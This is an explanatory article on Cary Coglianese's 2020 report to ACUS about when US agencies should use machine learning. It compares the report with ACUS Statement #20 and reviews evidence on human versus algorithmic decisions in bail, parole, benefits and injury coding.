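# Cary Coglianese's 2020 Report to ACUS on When Government Should Use Machine Learning

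## What did Coglianese write for ACUS, and what did ACUS adopt?

*A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* is a 75-page report on when a government agency should use software that learns from data to do work its officials now do. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania and director of its Penn Program on Regulation, wrote it for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) and completed it on 8 December 2020. The following week, ACUS adopted its own statement on the subject, Statement #20, "Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence". Only the statement is ACUS's official position, and its advice differs from the report's on a few important points.

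ACUS is a small independent federal agency (it had 18 employees in 2018) that studies how other agencies make rules, decide claims and run their programmes, and suggests improvements. Congress created it in 1964. ACUS wrote in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), the notice that published Statement #20, that its recommendations and statements "are not binding" and that the bodies that receive them decide what to do about them. Its members are senior officials, academics and private-sector experts, all unpaid except the chairman, according to an ACUS press release (2020). A draft becomes ACUS's view when the members, meeting in plenary session as the Assembly, vote to adopt it. They do not vote to adopt consultants' reports, and Coglianese states in his first footnote that the views in his are his alone and not necessarily those of ACUS, its staff or its members. He had served as a public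 member (one from outside government) and chaired ACUS's committee on rulemaking, but he wrote the report as a consultant.

### Machine learning and the black box

Coglianese uses "machine learning" to mean algorithms that find patterns in large amounts of data without a person specifying in advance the form of the model or which variables should count. Reading handwritten addresses for the Postal Service was one of the federal government's first non-military uses of such software. Handwritten rules for recognising a 7 would soon fail, because some people cross the stem and others write something close to a 1. Engineers instead collect many images of digits, label each with the right answer, and pick a general type of model with many adjustable parameters. The computer runs the images through the model, compares the outputs with the right answers, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce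 the errors, and repeats. The engineers then test the model on images that were not used in training.

In symbols, if x₁ … xₙ are the images, y₁ … yₙ the right answers, and f(x; θ) the model's output when its parameters have the values θ, training searches for the θ that makes

(1/n) · Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. This expression is the objective function, the mathematically stated goal of the system. Someone has to choose it. If the Postal Service also wanted errors to fall evenly on old and young letter-writers, it would have to write that wish into the formula, or training would do nothing to secure it.

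The finished model may work very well, but an engineer can print out every parameter and still be unable to explain why it read a particular squiggle as a 7, which is why such models are called "black boxes". Coglianese writes that people find it virtually impossible to work out how even the simpler algorithms arrived at their models. That goes rather far, and later in the report he describes tools that recover part of the answer. One shuffles the values of a single input variable across all the cases and measures how much worse the predictions get. If they get much worse, the variable mattered to the model, which is useful to know but doesn't establish a cause or justify a decision. Nobody minds the lack of an explanation when the model is reading an envelope, and a postal worker can redirect a misread letter. But a person whose claim for benefits fails will want to know why, and critics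 of government algorithms doubt that an agency could give an adequate answer.

Coglianese starts from the point that human officials' decisions can be hard to understand too. He sees the choice as one between a digital system and the people who do the job now, whose judgement he treats as a "human algorithm" with faults of its own. Critics, he thinks, tend to compare machine learning instead with an ideal of fair, accurate and explicable government that no agency achieves. Part I of the report collects evidence on human error, from tired surgeons to failures of group decision-making. Part II describes what machine learning does well, where government already uses it, and what might go wrong. In Part III he argues that no current legal doctrine categorically bars agencies from using it. He does not claim that machine learning would always improve on the human status quo, and Part IV, the framework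 of the title, gives agencies a way to decide task by task whether it would.

Coglianese credits Alicia Lai with major contributions to Parts I and II. He calls the report "this Article", and it reads like a law review article, with 344 footnotes and practical guidance that starts on page 62. He wrote it two years before ChatGPT was released and had in mind "narrow" systems, each good for a single well-defined task.

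### How the two documents came about

Coglianese's report was the second of two studies commissioned by ACUS's Office of the Chairman. The first, *Government by Algorithm*, by Engstrom, Ho and colleagues at Stanford and New York University, came out in February 2020. It examined how agencies were using AI, about which little was known beyond a few headline cases. The team started with ACUS's list of roughly 300 federal bodies and excluded those with fewer than 400 employees and active military and intelligence organisations. Between January and August 2019, they searched for evidence of AI use at the remaining 142, mostly on the web. They found signs of it at 64 (45 percent) and counted 157 separate uses.

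The 45 percent includes agencies that were only planning or piloting a tool. Of the 157 uses, only 53 were in full operation, and the ten most active agencies accounted for 77. For 61 percent of the uses, the public documents held too little technical detail for the team's computer scientists to identify the method. Agency staff had built 84 of the tools themselves, contrary to the common picture of agencies buying algorithms from contractors.

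Coglianese took many of the federal examples in his Part II from this team's work, but his own assignment was different. ACUS described it as a study of the comparative strengths and weaknesses of human decision making and AI, meant to identify areas where agencies should explore using AI. The comparison with people, which is central to the report, was therefore part of the project as ACUS presented it.

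Coglianese's first version, *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning (Draft Report)*, is dated 19 October 2020. ACUS's ad hoc committee on agency use of AI met four days later. John Cooney, a senior fellow at ACUS, chaired the committee, and he and Mark Thomson, ACUS's deputy research director, later described its work in The Regulatory Review's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Agencies* (2021). They wrote that dozens of ACUS members took part, along with outside experts, and that the group met four times and went through several drafts.

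ACUS staff wrote the first of those drafts, *Draft Statement on Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence 11.6.20* (2020), and posted it as a starting point for a meeting on 9 November, before the committee or either team of consultants had reviewed it. ACUS's project page, *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), lists further drafts of 20 and 30 November. Jonathan Hill of the Office of Management and Budget, Anthony Shults of the Department of Justice and Melissa Netram of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission each sent a marked-up text on 3 December, the day before the committee's last meeting. Others were still sending comments on 14 December.

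The clearest traces of all this in the adopted text are small and appear to come from Jeffrey Lubbers, a special counsel to ACUS. In *Comment from Special Counsel Jeffrey S. Lubbers* (2020), dated 11 December, he said he had never heard of the US Digital Service, a team of government technologists that the draft mentioned in a footnote, and proposed adding that it sits within the Executive Office of the President. The adopted footnote has those words, which can hardly be a coincidence. He also asked how the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs the information that agencies collect from the public, related to the section about data. That section now ends with advice to review the laws that affect an agency as a collector of data, and a footnote cites the Act, though this match could be a coincidence.

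Nothing comparable links Statement #20 to Coglianese. His final report came four days after the committee's last meeting, so the members could have seen only earlier versions while they worked. He thanks committee members for their comments, which suggests that they had some influence on his report. The Assembly adopted the statement and six recommendations on other matters at its online plenary of 16 and 17 December, and the statement appeared in the Federal Register on 22 January 2021.

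### What ACUS asks agencies to consider

The statement is about ten pages long and covers AI in general. ACUS gives no fixed definition of AI because no definition is generally agreed on. The nine headings are transparency, harmful bias, technical capacity, obtaining AI systems, data, privacy, security, decisional authority (who really makes the decision), and oversight.

On transparency, ACUS advises an agency to decide first whom it means to be transparent to, since the public, the courts, Congress and the agency's own officials need different things. How much an agency should disclose also depends on how it uses the system. An agency that decides individual claims has to give reasons, so it may need a system it can explain, even if that system is less accurate. If an agency is looking for fraud, it has reason to keep its system's workings secret, because the people it is looking for would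 use the information to avoid being caught. ACUS is unusually firm that agencies should not sign contracts for proprietary systems unless they are confident that people inside and outside the agency will have adequate access to information about them.

In the section on bias, ACUS notes that AI can reduce the effect of human biases or spread them at scale. It also draws attention to feedback. If a system sends inspectors mainly to one district, for example, they will find most of their violations there, and a system retrained on that data will favor the same district more strongly. ACUS's remedies are to refresh systems periodically, test them in conditions like those in which they will operate, and have people from several disciplines inspect the results.

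ACUS also advises agencies to estimate long-term as well as initial costs, and to make sure they have people who understand the systems, if necessary by borrowing staff, running prize competitions or working with universities. Buying a system may get an agency a more sophisticated tool sooner, but building one may produce a better fit and develop some expertise within the agency. The training data should reflect the conditions in which the system will be used, a requirement that Coglianese discusses as external validity. ACUS asks agencies to manage privacy risks from a system's development to its retirement, and to consider that someone might tamper with the training data or learn to fool the finished model.

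ACUS gives the most space to oversight. Some oversight comes from outside the agency, through inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, Congress and lawsuits. ACUS notes that if a system narrows officials' discretion or determines people's rights, someone could sue, arguing that it amounts to a legislative rule, which the agency should have put out for public comment. Within agencies, ACUS calls for regular evaluation throughout a system's life, because an explanation of the model may no longer be accurate after the model changes.

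### Where the statement and the report part ways

Coglianese and ACUS agree that an agency should consider the alternatives before it judges an AI system. On harmful bias, ACUS tells agencies to weigh the biases of an AI system and of other options, such as the existing system it would assist or replace. On oversight, it adds that the relevant question will often be whether the AI system outperforms the alternatives.

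ACUS did not necessarily take its advice on benchmarking from Coglianese. Engstrom and colleagues had already recommended that agencies "benchmark" their tools by setting aside a random sample of cases for people to decide, and ACUS uses the same verb. Other ACUS passages also closely resemble parts of that earlier study, including the warning about regulated parties gaming a system and the suggestion of competitions and university partnerships. ACUS cites both reports in a single footnote and does not say which ideas came from which.

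Even where they agree, Coglianese and ACUS differ on what a system should be compared with. For Coglianese, it need only be better than the status quo. ACUS would let an agency compare it with the status quo "or some hypothetical state of affairs". That wording allows a comparison that Coglianese does not press, between the machine and a human process that the agency has improved.

In discussing decisional authority, ACUS emphasizes dangers that a comparison of error rates can miss. Officials may hand too much responsibility to a system and fail to notice when it is wrong. ACUS accepts that risk in some settings, for instance where the system has recently proved significantly better than the alternatives. Coglianese could agree with that much. But ACUS adds that if officials follow the algorithm by reflex, discretion that the law gave them passes in practice to whoever designed the system.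 Coglianese expects a system that only gives an official one factor to weigh to be easier to defend in court than a system whose result stands unless an official overrides it, or one that makes the final decision itself. Yet where officials adopt the algorithm's answer by reflex, that one factor decides the outcome, and the distinction loses much of its meaning.

ACUS also says that an agency may want a human to make a decision for reasons "wholly apart from decisional accuracy", even where the law does not require it. The agency may consider whether people will find a system unfair or inhumane. Coglianese's framework counts such reactions as user satisfaction or as a risk of lawsuits and controversy, and a large enough gain in performance could outweigh them. ACUS lets an agency act on them without showing that the machine performs worse.

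ACUS does not say in Statement #20 how much weight agencies should give each of these considerations. If an agency finds that a system is faster but harder to explain, or more accurate overall but worse for one group, ACUS treats both facts as important but does not say which should prevail. Thomson and Cooney describe this as a conscious choice. They argue that agencies have different tasks and constraints, so the right trade-off is a policy question for each agency to settle. The technology was also changing quickly, so advice about particular tools would soon have become outdated, whereas principles such as reason-giving and accountability would last.

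The second argument explains less than the first. A rule that no agency should adopt a system less accurate than the officials it replaces would not mention any technology, so it would not become outdated. The obstacle to such a rule is disagreement about values, and perhaps also that ACUS works by consensus among members who include senior officials of the agencies it advises. Coglianese spoke only for himself and was free to go further. He suggests that administrators rate the human process and the digital one on the same criteria and compare the ratings, but he too leaves them to decide how much each criterion should count.

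## Are human officials the right standard for judging machine learning?

Critics object that machine learning systems are complex, hard to explain, biased and unaccountable. Coglianese answers that government already has all of these faults because it runs on "human algorithms", his term for the workings of officials' brains and the procedures they use to make decisions together. Judges may write opinions that merely rationalise decisions they reached through intuition or ideology, and nobody expects them to give the psychological causes of their rulings. If people and machines share the same kinds of fault, finding one in a machine is little reason to prefer people, and an agency has to ask which process does the particular job better.

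The argument for judging machine learning against human officials doesn't depend on calling human judgment an "algorithm." It requires only that officials make mistakes and that an agency could measure them. The metaphor is also imperfect. A brain and a trained model may both turn facts into decisions by steps that nobody can fully trace, but a claimant can question an official, and the official can notice that a case is unlike any other.

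Coglianese takes most of his evidence for the first premise from psychology and medicine. Working memory holds about four variables, and some judges stay on the bench after their memories have begun to fail. People anchor on the first number they hear and favour evidence for what they already believe, and groups suppress dissent. In one of his better examples, Danish politicians could pick the better of two schools when the labels were "School A" and "School B", but did much worse when the labels revealed that one was private. Little of this was measured in agencies, so an administrator can't use it to estimate how often her own staff make mistakes. Coglianese also describes a remedy that requires no machine learning. Surgical teams that used a one-page checklist from the World Health Organization had fewer deaths and complications. This complicates his case, because an agency whose officials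 forget things has alternatives to the status quo other than machine learning.

### Inconsistent judges

Coglianese's most striking evidence from an agency concerns disability benefits. More than a thousand Social Security adjudicators decide these claims. In 2011 TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, compared the fifteen most active judges in one Dallas office and found grant rates from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. Three granted no more than 30 percent of claims, and three others granted more than 70 percent. Coglianese says in a footnote that the Social Security Administration sharply disputed aspects of the study. In a Harvard seminar the spring after the report, Coglianese (2021) gave the 10 and 90 percent figures for the agency's judges in general and didn't mention Dallas or the dispute.

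Whether the spread is alarming depends on how the office assigned cases. If it assigned them at random, luck can't explain the difference, because a judge who grants half of all claims in the long run will nearly always grant between 45 and 55 percent of any 400. If some judges got harder cases, part of the gap might be justified. Even a gap due entirely to the judges would show only that some of them were wrong, not which ones. Consistency also doesn't guarantee correct decisions, since a system that refused every claim would be perfectly consistent. A system trained on the Dallas office's past rulings would learn some average of its strict and generous judges and apply it to every claimant, even though nobody had chosen that standard.

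The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan make a similar complaint about criminal courts, writing that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and that a single judge varies from day to day. As an example of such variation, Coglianese cites a famous study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011). They examined about 1,100 rulings by eight judges, whose days were divided into three sessions by food breaks. The rate of favourable rulings was about 65 percent at the start of a session, fell almost to zero by the end, and returned to about 65 percent after a break. Coglianese attributes the fall to fatigue, and in his seminar he called the effect "well documented".

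The evidence that hunger or fatigue made the parole judges harsher is much weaker than Coglianese's report suggests. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out in 2011 that the order of the cases wasn't random. The board tried to finish with one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who win less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. Andreas Glöckner (2016) then showed by simulation that much of the drop could come from sensible time management. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the session with a run of refusals, even without being hungry. Fatigue may still have had some effect, but nobody can infer its size from the 65-point fall in the rate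 of favourable rulings. Coglianese mentions neither criticism, though both were published years before his report.

### Bail and injury codes

Coglianese's most important figure for the performance of algorithms comes from bail. He writes that algorithms can reduce jailing by 41.9 percent without any increase in crime. That result comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on New York City arrest records. They then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, a policy that no court tried. In the study, "crime" mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider.

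A simulation like this has to estimate outcomes that nobody saw, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60 of them, and six fail to appear. She jails the other 40 because of something she saw or heard that the data don't include. An analyst who assumes the two groups are alike will predict four failures among the 40. If the judge was right about them, twelve might have failed to appear if released. Judges probably do use unrecorded information, and estimates that ignore it may be "badly biased", according to *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018).

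Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way round the problem. Some judges are more lenient than others, and cases reached them more or less at random. The team took people whom lenient judges had released, used the model to select the riskiest of them for jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and compared the results. This comparison used only observed outcomes, and the model still did better. Its advantage is therefore probably real, but the 41.9 percent figure depends on estimated outcomes for people in jail and on the assumption that judges would follow the model's recommendations.

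The Bureau of Labor Statistics provides a more modest example with fewer of these difficulties. It collects injury reports from about 200,000 businesses and codes each incident by occupation, event, injury and other details. It began using machine learning for this in 2014, and the software eventually assigned 81 percent of the codes, with better average accuracy than a trained human coder. Coglianese's report distinguishes the software's share of the work from its accuracy, but in his seminar he conflated them, saying that the system could code about 81 percent of reports more accurately than people. If the software takes the easier reports and leaves the rest to staff, a fair test would also have to give both the same reports.

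That test is easy to run, because an expert can reread any report and see whether the code is right, whether a person or a machine assigned it. No one can check a decision to jail someone this way, because no one can observe what that person would have done if released. A wrong code also makes a statistic less accurate but doesn't harm the injured worker. The evidence that a machine does better is therefore strongest for a task where mistakes do little harm, and an agency can't simply assume the same result for decisions about benefits or liberty.

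Coglianese is cautious about claims that machine learning outperforms people in medicine. He reports that software has outdone dermatologists at classifying images of skin lesions, but he also cites a review which found that many studies comparing deep learning with clinicians had weak methods and hadn't tested the software in real conditions. He recommends "caution and further study" to counter hype, and he should have given the same warning about his bail figure.

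### Is a biased algorithm easier to fix?

Coglianese accepts that data can carry old prejudices into a model, that a badly chosen goal or variable can add to them, and that deleting race or sex from the data doesn't guarantee a fair result. His defence is that biased algorithms are "almost certainly easier to fix than biased people". To catch employers discriminating, researchers had to send out fictitious résumés for months. An auditor can feed cases to an algorithm and see what comes out. It is surely easier, he adds, to retrain one algorithm than two million government employees, and training people out of their implicit biases has a modest effect at best. (He also lists the résumé experiment among the harms of biased data in algorithms. That is a slip, since the employers were human.)

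His example of a quick repair is a health-care algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. Hospitals used it to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had given it the wrong objective function, training it to predict what a patient would cost as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Changing the target to one that combined cost with health reduced the bias by 84 percent, and it didn't require changing the minds of thousands of doctors.

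The case illustrates the opposite worry just as well. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million Americans a year, whereas a prejudiced doctor harms only that doctor's patients. The fault was also hard to see. Black and white patients with the same score later had about the same medical costs, so an auditor who checked only whether the tool predicted costs, as its developers intended, would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem because they had both the patients' scores and their medical records, which outsiders seldom get. The fix Coglianese describes was a prototype, not a correction in every hospital that used such software.

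If one official in ten misreads a rule, about a tenth of claimants suffer, and some of them will win on appeal before someone who reads it correctly. If an agency instead relies on a single system with a one in ten chance of misreading the rule, the expected number of wrong decisions is the same, but the error affects every claimant or none, and running the system again will repeat it. Officials can also make the same error as one another, since they can share a prejudice. With a single system, one correction fixes the error for everyone. Coglianese is right that this central repair is an advantage, provided that someone is looking for the fault, has the data to find it and has the authority to order a change.

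Coglianese's account of Amazon shows how easily a failed tool can be mistaken for a successful correction of bias. According to the report, Amazon used hundreds of models to examine its hiring, learned that words such as "executed", which are more common on men's résumés, were associated with being hired, and could then warn its managers. In the seminar, he described Amazon's screening tools as a case of bias against female applicants. Amazon did detect the problem, but it eventually abandoned the tool because its engineers couldn't be sure they had removed every such pattern.

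### Officials who use algorithms

Coglianese and Alicia Lai turned the report into a law review article, *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), and moved the comparison of human and machine algorithms from the opening pages to the title. They count legislative, judicial and administrative procedures as human algorithms and add free riding to the list of ways in which groups fail. Their conclusion is as conditional as the report's.

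Their short version of the article, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* in The Regulatory Review, is less guarded. They write that agencies must choose between a status quo driven by human algorithms and a potentially more promising future that relies on digital ones. But agencies can also hire more people, or give officials an algorithm and let them decide. The article itself mentions that the Internal Revenue Service was trying to hire up to 10,000 people to clear a backlog of as many as 35 million tax returns. Coglianese's framework allows for the last arrangement, in which officials decide with an algorithm's help, but evidence about people alone and machines alone isn't enough to predict how well it will work.

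Bail again provides some of the best evidence, this time from randomised trials. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. For *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score computed from the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. A second formula turns the score into a recommendation. Both formulas are fixed, so this isn't machine learning, but the question about the judge is the same.

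In 1,891 cases, seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but did not make the decisions more accurate. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the recommendation, while the formula recommended it in more than a third.

No group of defendants had the formula alone decide their bail. The researchers could still estimate how it would have done, because whenever the judge released someone for whom the formula called for cash bail, they saw how that person behaved. The gap lay in the cases where the judge required bail and the formula favoured release, about 9 percent of those decided without the score. For these they calculated the best and worst results that the formula could have had. They scored each way of deciding by

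R = FN + ℓ · FP

where FN is the share of all cases in which someone was released and then missed court or was arrested again, FP is the share in which cash bail fell on someone who would have caused no trouble, and ℓ is the harm of the second mistake relative to the first. The lower R is, the better.

The formula alone imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. In a longer preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) calculated how the result changes with ℓ. The judge was reliably better when ℓ was at least 1.63 for missed court dates and at least 0.35 for new violent crime. They found no value between 0.01 and 100 at which the formula was reliably better. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, and it was also harsher than the judge.

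These are interim results from one county, covering about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. Llama 3 is far behind the models of late 2026, and it hadn't been trained on what Dane County's defendants went on to do. The trial therefore doesn't refute Kleinberg and colleagues, whose model was trained on local outcomes, but it does show that courts can adopt an algorithm that is worse than the judge it advises.

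In a larger trial of the same score in Utah, the judges were harsher than the score. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges made the first decision from written files, without a hearing. In 52.7 percent of the cases decided without the score, they required cash bail where the recommendation would have been release. They released 23.6 percent of people without cash bail when they had the score, compared with 18.3 percent when they didn't. The same score, with recommendations adapted to local policy, was thus stricter than the judge in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges in Utah. An agency could therefore learn little about its own officials from either result.

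Releasing more people doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, and Imai and colleagues warn that raw rearrest rates can't show whether the decisions were better. They also object that a risk score predicts what a person will do if released, when the judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Some people would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and some would be arrested again either way. Bail would stop others from committing a crime, and would lead a fourth group to commit one. A score could predict behaviour after release perfectly and still not identify the people whom bail would stop. An agency that compares officials with a machine on predictive accuracy may therefore be testing both on the wrong question.

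Averages also hide differences among officials. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely than the others to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one predicted little. The sample is small, but the study suggests that discretion helps when the person using it knows which extra facts matter. The review also covers an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who didn't, but still did worse than the algorithm. The advice also had different effects on how they treated high-risk Black and white defendants.

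Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, drew a broader conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) after examining 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. They follow bad advice, override good advice and seldom notice the difference. The official's presence then makes a flawed system look safe and gives the agency someone to blame. In discussing the law on delegation, Coglianese writes that concerns about human accountability "will be muted" when humans stay in the loop. Green sees the muting of those concerns as the danger. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that its officials can oversee it, before adopting it.

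Green's evidence could lead an agency to remove either its officials or the algorithm. If officials make an algorithm's results worse, an administrator who cares only about accuracy has a reason to remove the officials. Green thinks the agency should do without the algorithm when a decision needs human judgement but oversight doesn't work. The administrator can use Coglianese's comparison to find out how many errors each choice would cause, but only if she tests her officials with the system as well as without it.

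## How should an agency decide whether to use machine learning?

Part IV of Coglianese's report is about weighing gains of one kind against losses of another. He thinks administrators have to do this for each task before paying for a system, before putting it to use, and again when it is running.

### Three ways of weighing

In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), a case about ending a man's disability benefits, the Supreme Court set out a test that weighs the private interests at stake, the risk of error and the government's costs. Courts use the test to judge a single procedure. Coglianese adapts it to compare two. He doesn't write it as a formula, but his description amounts to preferring the machine when

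(e_H − e_M) · s > c_M − c_H

where e_H and e_M are the error rates of the human officials and the machine, s is the average harm that an error does, and c_H and c_M are the costs of deciding a case. The left side is the harm avoided per case and the right side is the extra cost. Coglianese assumes that s is the same whoever decides. He also expects the machine to be cheaper, which makes the right side negative, so any machine at least as accurate as the officials will pass. That is why he thinks the test nearly reduces to accuracy.

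The formula is more lenient than that. If a machine saves $60 a case and an average error does $1,000 of harm, the machine passes even with an error rate five percentage points higher than the officials', because the extra errors cost only $50 a case. The average harm per error, s, may also differ between the machine and the officials. For example, it may be higher for the machine if the machine wrongly refuses people more often and wrongly pays them less often. Since the formula uses averages, it gives the same result whether the errors are spread evenly or fall mostly on one group.

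In principle, benefit-cost analysis assigns a monetary value to every consequence of each option, and the agency chooses the option with the larger net benefit. Coglianese doubts that administrators can always do this. For example, a system might be more accurate and efficient overall but make more mistakes against members of a racial group that has long suffered discrimination. He thinks it may be neither meaningful nor justifiable to express that efficiency and that unfairness in the same unit.

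Coglianese prefers a looser method, multi-factor analysis. The administrator lists the criteria, rates each option on each one with a plus, a minus or something in between, and puts the ratings in a table. A table shows a loss to one group that a single total could hide, but the administrator still has to choose between the options.

### What an agency needs before it starts

Coglianese's checklist begins with preconditions, because an agency that can't build a working system has nothing to compare. The agency needs computing capacity, usable records, and people who understand both statistics and the programme. In 2020 such people were scarce, few went into government, and some agencies were still spending their money on maintaining obsolete computer systems. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) made adequate resources a formal precondition, and included the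 cost of maintaining, overseeing and securing a system after it is built.

The other preconditions concern the task itself. Its goal has to be precise enough to write as an objective function. "Decide eligibility as accurately as possible" will do. "Decide accurately and treat minority applicants fairly" won't, because fairness could mean awarding benefits in proportion to each group's share of the population, or its share of the applicants, or it could mean wrongly refusing each group equally often. Even after choosing a definition, the agency must decide how much accuracy to give up for it. One common way to write the combined goal is to minimise

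E + λ · D

where E is the error rate, D is the gap between groups on the chosen measure, and λ is the price of the gap in errors. At λ = 0.5, the agency would accept up to one extra percentage point of error for every two points by which the gap narrows. Engineers can build a system for any λ, but they have no authority to choose it, and Coglianese warns that neither the statute nor public opinion may supply an answer.

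Coglianese writes that a trade-off between accuracy and reducing bias will almost surely exist, though a few pages earlier he cites research suggesting that developers can sometimes reduce bias without losing much accuracy. Both can be true if the loss is often small. An agency should then find out how much accuracy it would lose before it abandons a task because people can't agree on how much loss to accept. Officials make the same trade-off when they apply a word like "reasonable", but they can agree on the result in a case without stating how much of one goal they gave up for the other.

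A goal can also be precise but wrong. Federal regulators once set standards for medicine and chemical containers according to how well they kept children from opening them. Manufacturers met the standards with containers that adults could hardly open either, and many adults left them open after use. The regulators had to redefine their objective. A machine learning system would have optimized for the original objective, just as the manufacturers did.

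The agency also needs data on many similar cases. Records may exist only on paper, or in separate databases with no common identifier to link a person's entries. Some tasks don't produce comparable cases. Coglianese thinks an agency could more easily train a system to read chest X-rays for black lung benefits than to decide asylum claims. An asylum applicant needs a "well-founded fear" of persecution, which must be genuine and objectively reasonable, and the circumstances that could justify such a fear vary widely.

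The last precondition is external validity, or how well the training data match the cases the system will be used on. An economic forecasting model trained in ordinary years may fail in a recession caused by a pandemic. But human forecasters did badly in the pandemic too, and Coglianese asks which of the two would be more "brittle". Coglianese and Lai explicitly require a system to have greater external validity than the human alternative. This standard is consistent with the rest of the argument, but it is hard to use as a precondition. An agency can check beforehand whether its records are recent and cover the right people, but it usually can't know whether a system will cope with change better than its staff until it has built and tried it.

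### Outcomes and how to measure them

If a task roughly meets the preconditions, the administrator compares the results of machine learning with those of the current process. Coglianese first considers the agency's own goals, asking whether the system would be more accurate, faster, cheaper or more consistent. He then considers the people who deal with it directly, including whether some of them do disproportionately badly and whether they feel well served. A poor chatbot may still be better than hours on hold. He also cites eBay, whose customers were more likely to come back after using its automated dispute system than if they had never had a dispute. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since people who have disputes may be the ones who trade most, and a benefits claimant can't switch to another provider.

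Effects on the wider public matter when mistakes can harm people who never used the system. A misdirected letter affects few people, but a pilot's licence granted in error endangers passengers. For every criterion, Coglianese wants agencies to consider how much better or worse machine learning would be. The Postal Service might reasonably accept a few more sorting mistakes for a large saving, but a regulator looking for hazards on offshore oil rigs shouldn't accept more mistakes for that reason.

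To get these figures, Coglianese recommends testing a system on past cases and then perhaps running it alongside the officials for a while. Once it has replaced them, the agency should evaluate it early, before the people who know how to do the job have left. It should also check that each upgrade improves on the previous version, or at least causes no unacceptable problems. Coglianese and Lai add that agencies should publish the results and consider an outside audit.

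Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, develop a more demanding test from the earlier ACUS study, in which the agency reserves a random set of cases for officials to decide without the system. The selection should be random because comparing volunteers with everyone else can mislead. To assess software that groups similar cases, the Social Security Administration compared offices that chose to use it with offices that refused, so any improvement could have come from keener managers. Unlike a pilot that ends when the system goes live, reserved cases would also let the agency detect when the system had stopped working well because claimants or conditions had changed, and would keep some officials in practice.

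Engstrom and Ho acknowledge several weaknesses. Officials who have used the software may come to look only for the errors it flags. They may take unusual care over the reserved cases if they fear for their jobs, or unusually little if they like the system. The people whose cases the agency reserves also miss any benefit of the new system. And when an official and the machine disagree, someone still has to work out the correct answer.

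### The risk of a lawsuit

Coglianese's last set of factors concerns the risk of litigation and public controversy. He puts them in a table with two rows, for low and high stakes, and three columns for the algorithm's role: an input for an official to weigh, a default that an official can override, or a final decision. Other things being equal, the risk rises with both the stakes and the algorithm's control over the outcome.

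Coglianese sees no meaningful risk of litigation over software that reads addresses, which is a low-stakes default. He also sees none over a chatbot that resets staff passwords, because the stakes are so low, even though the chatbot makes the final decision. A risk score used in criminal sentencing has high stakes, but a court may well accept it as an input, as Wisconsin's supreme court did. For high-stakes defaults and decisions, Coglianese and Lai tell administrators to expect controversy or a legal challenge.

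These are risks to the agency, which aren't the same as risks to the people it serves. Claimants who can't afford a lawyer may suffer serious harm without causing the agency any legal trouble. Coglianese argues that high stakes can make a large improvement in performance even more important, and he doesn't treat them as a reason to avoid machine learning. His argument is sound if the agency has measured the improvement. He suggests managing the legal risk through careful planning, validation and public engagement.

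### An invented example

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year, and its officials get 12,000 of them wrong. In a trial, a machine learning system gets 9,000 wrong, and it is also cheaper and faster. But among 20,000 claimants from one ethnic group, wrongful denials rise from 1,000 to 1,400. All of these figures are made up. Coglianese's method produces a table like this:

| Criterion | Officials | Machine learning |
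|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100,000 claims | 12,000 (−) | 9,000 (+) |
| Cost and speed | − | + |
| Wrongful denials among the group's 20,000 claimants | 1,000 (+/−) | 1,400 (−) |

The system does better on two rows and worse on one, but counting rows would be a poor way to decide, since the agency could split "cost and speed" into two rows and add another in the system's favor. With the system, wrongful denials in the group rise by 400, while all other errors fall by 3,400, from 11,000 to 7,600. The system therefore avoids 8.5 other errors for each additional wrongful denial in the group. The framework doesn't specify how to weigh these errors against each other, but an administrator who thinks one such denial is worse than 8.5 of the other errors should keep the officials.

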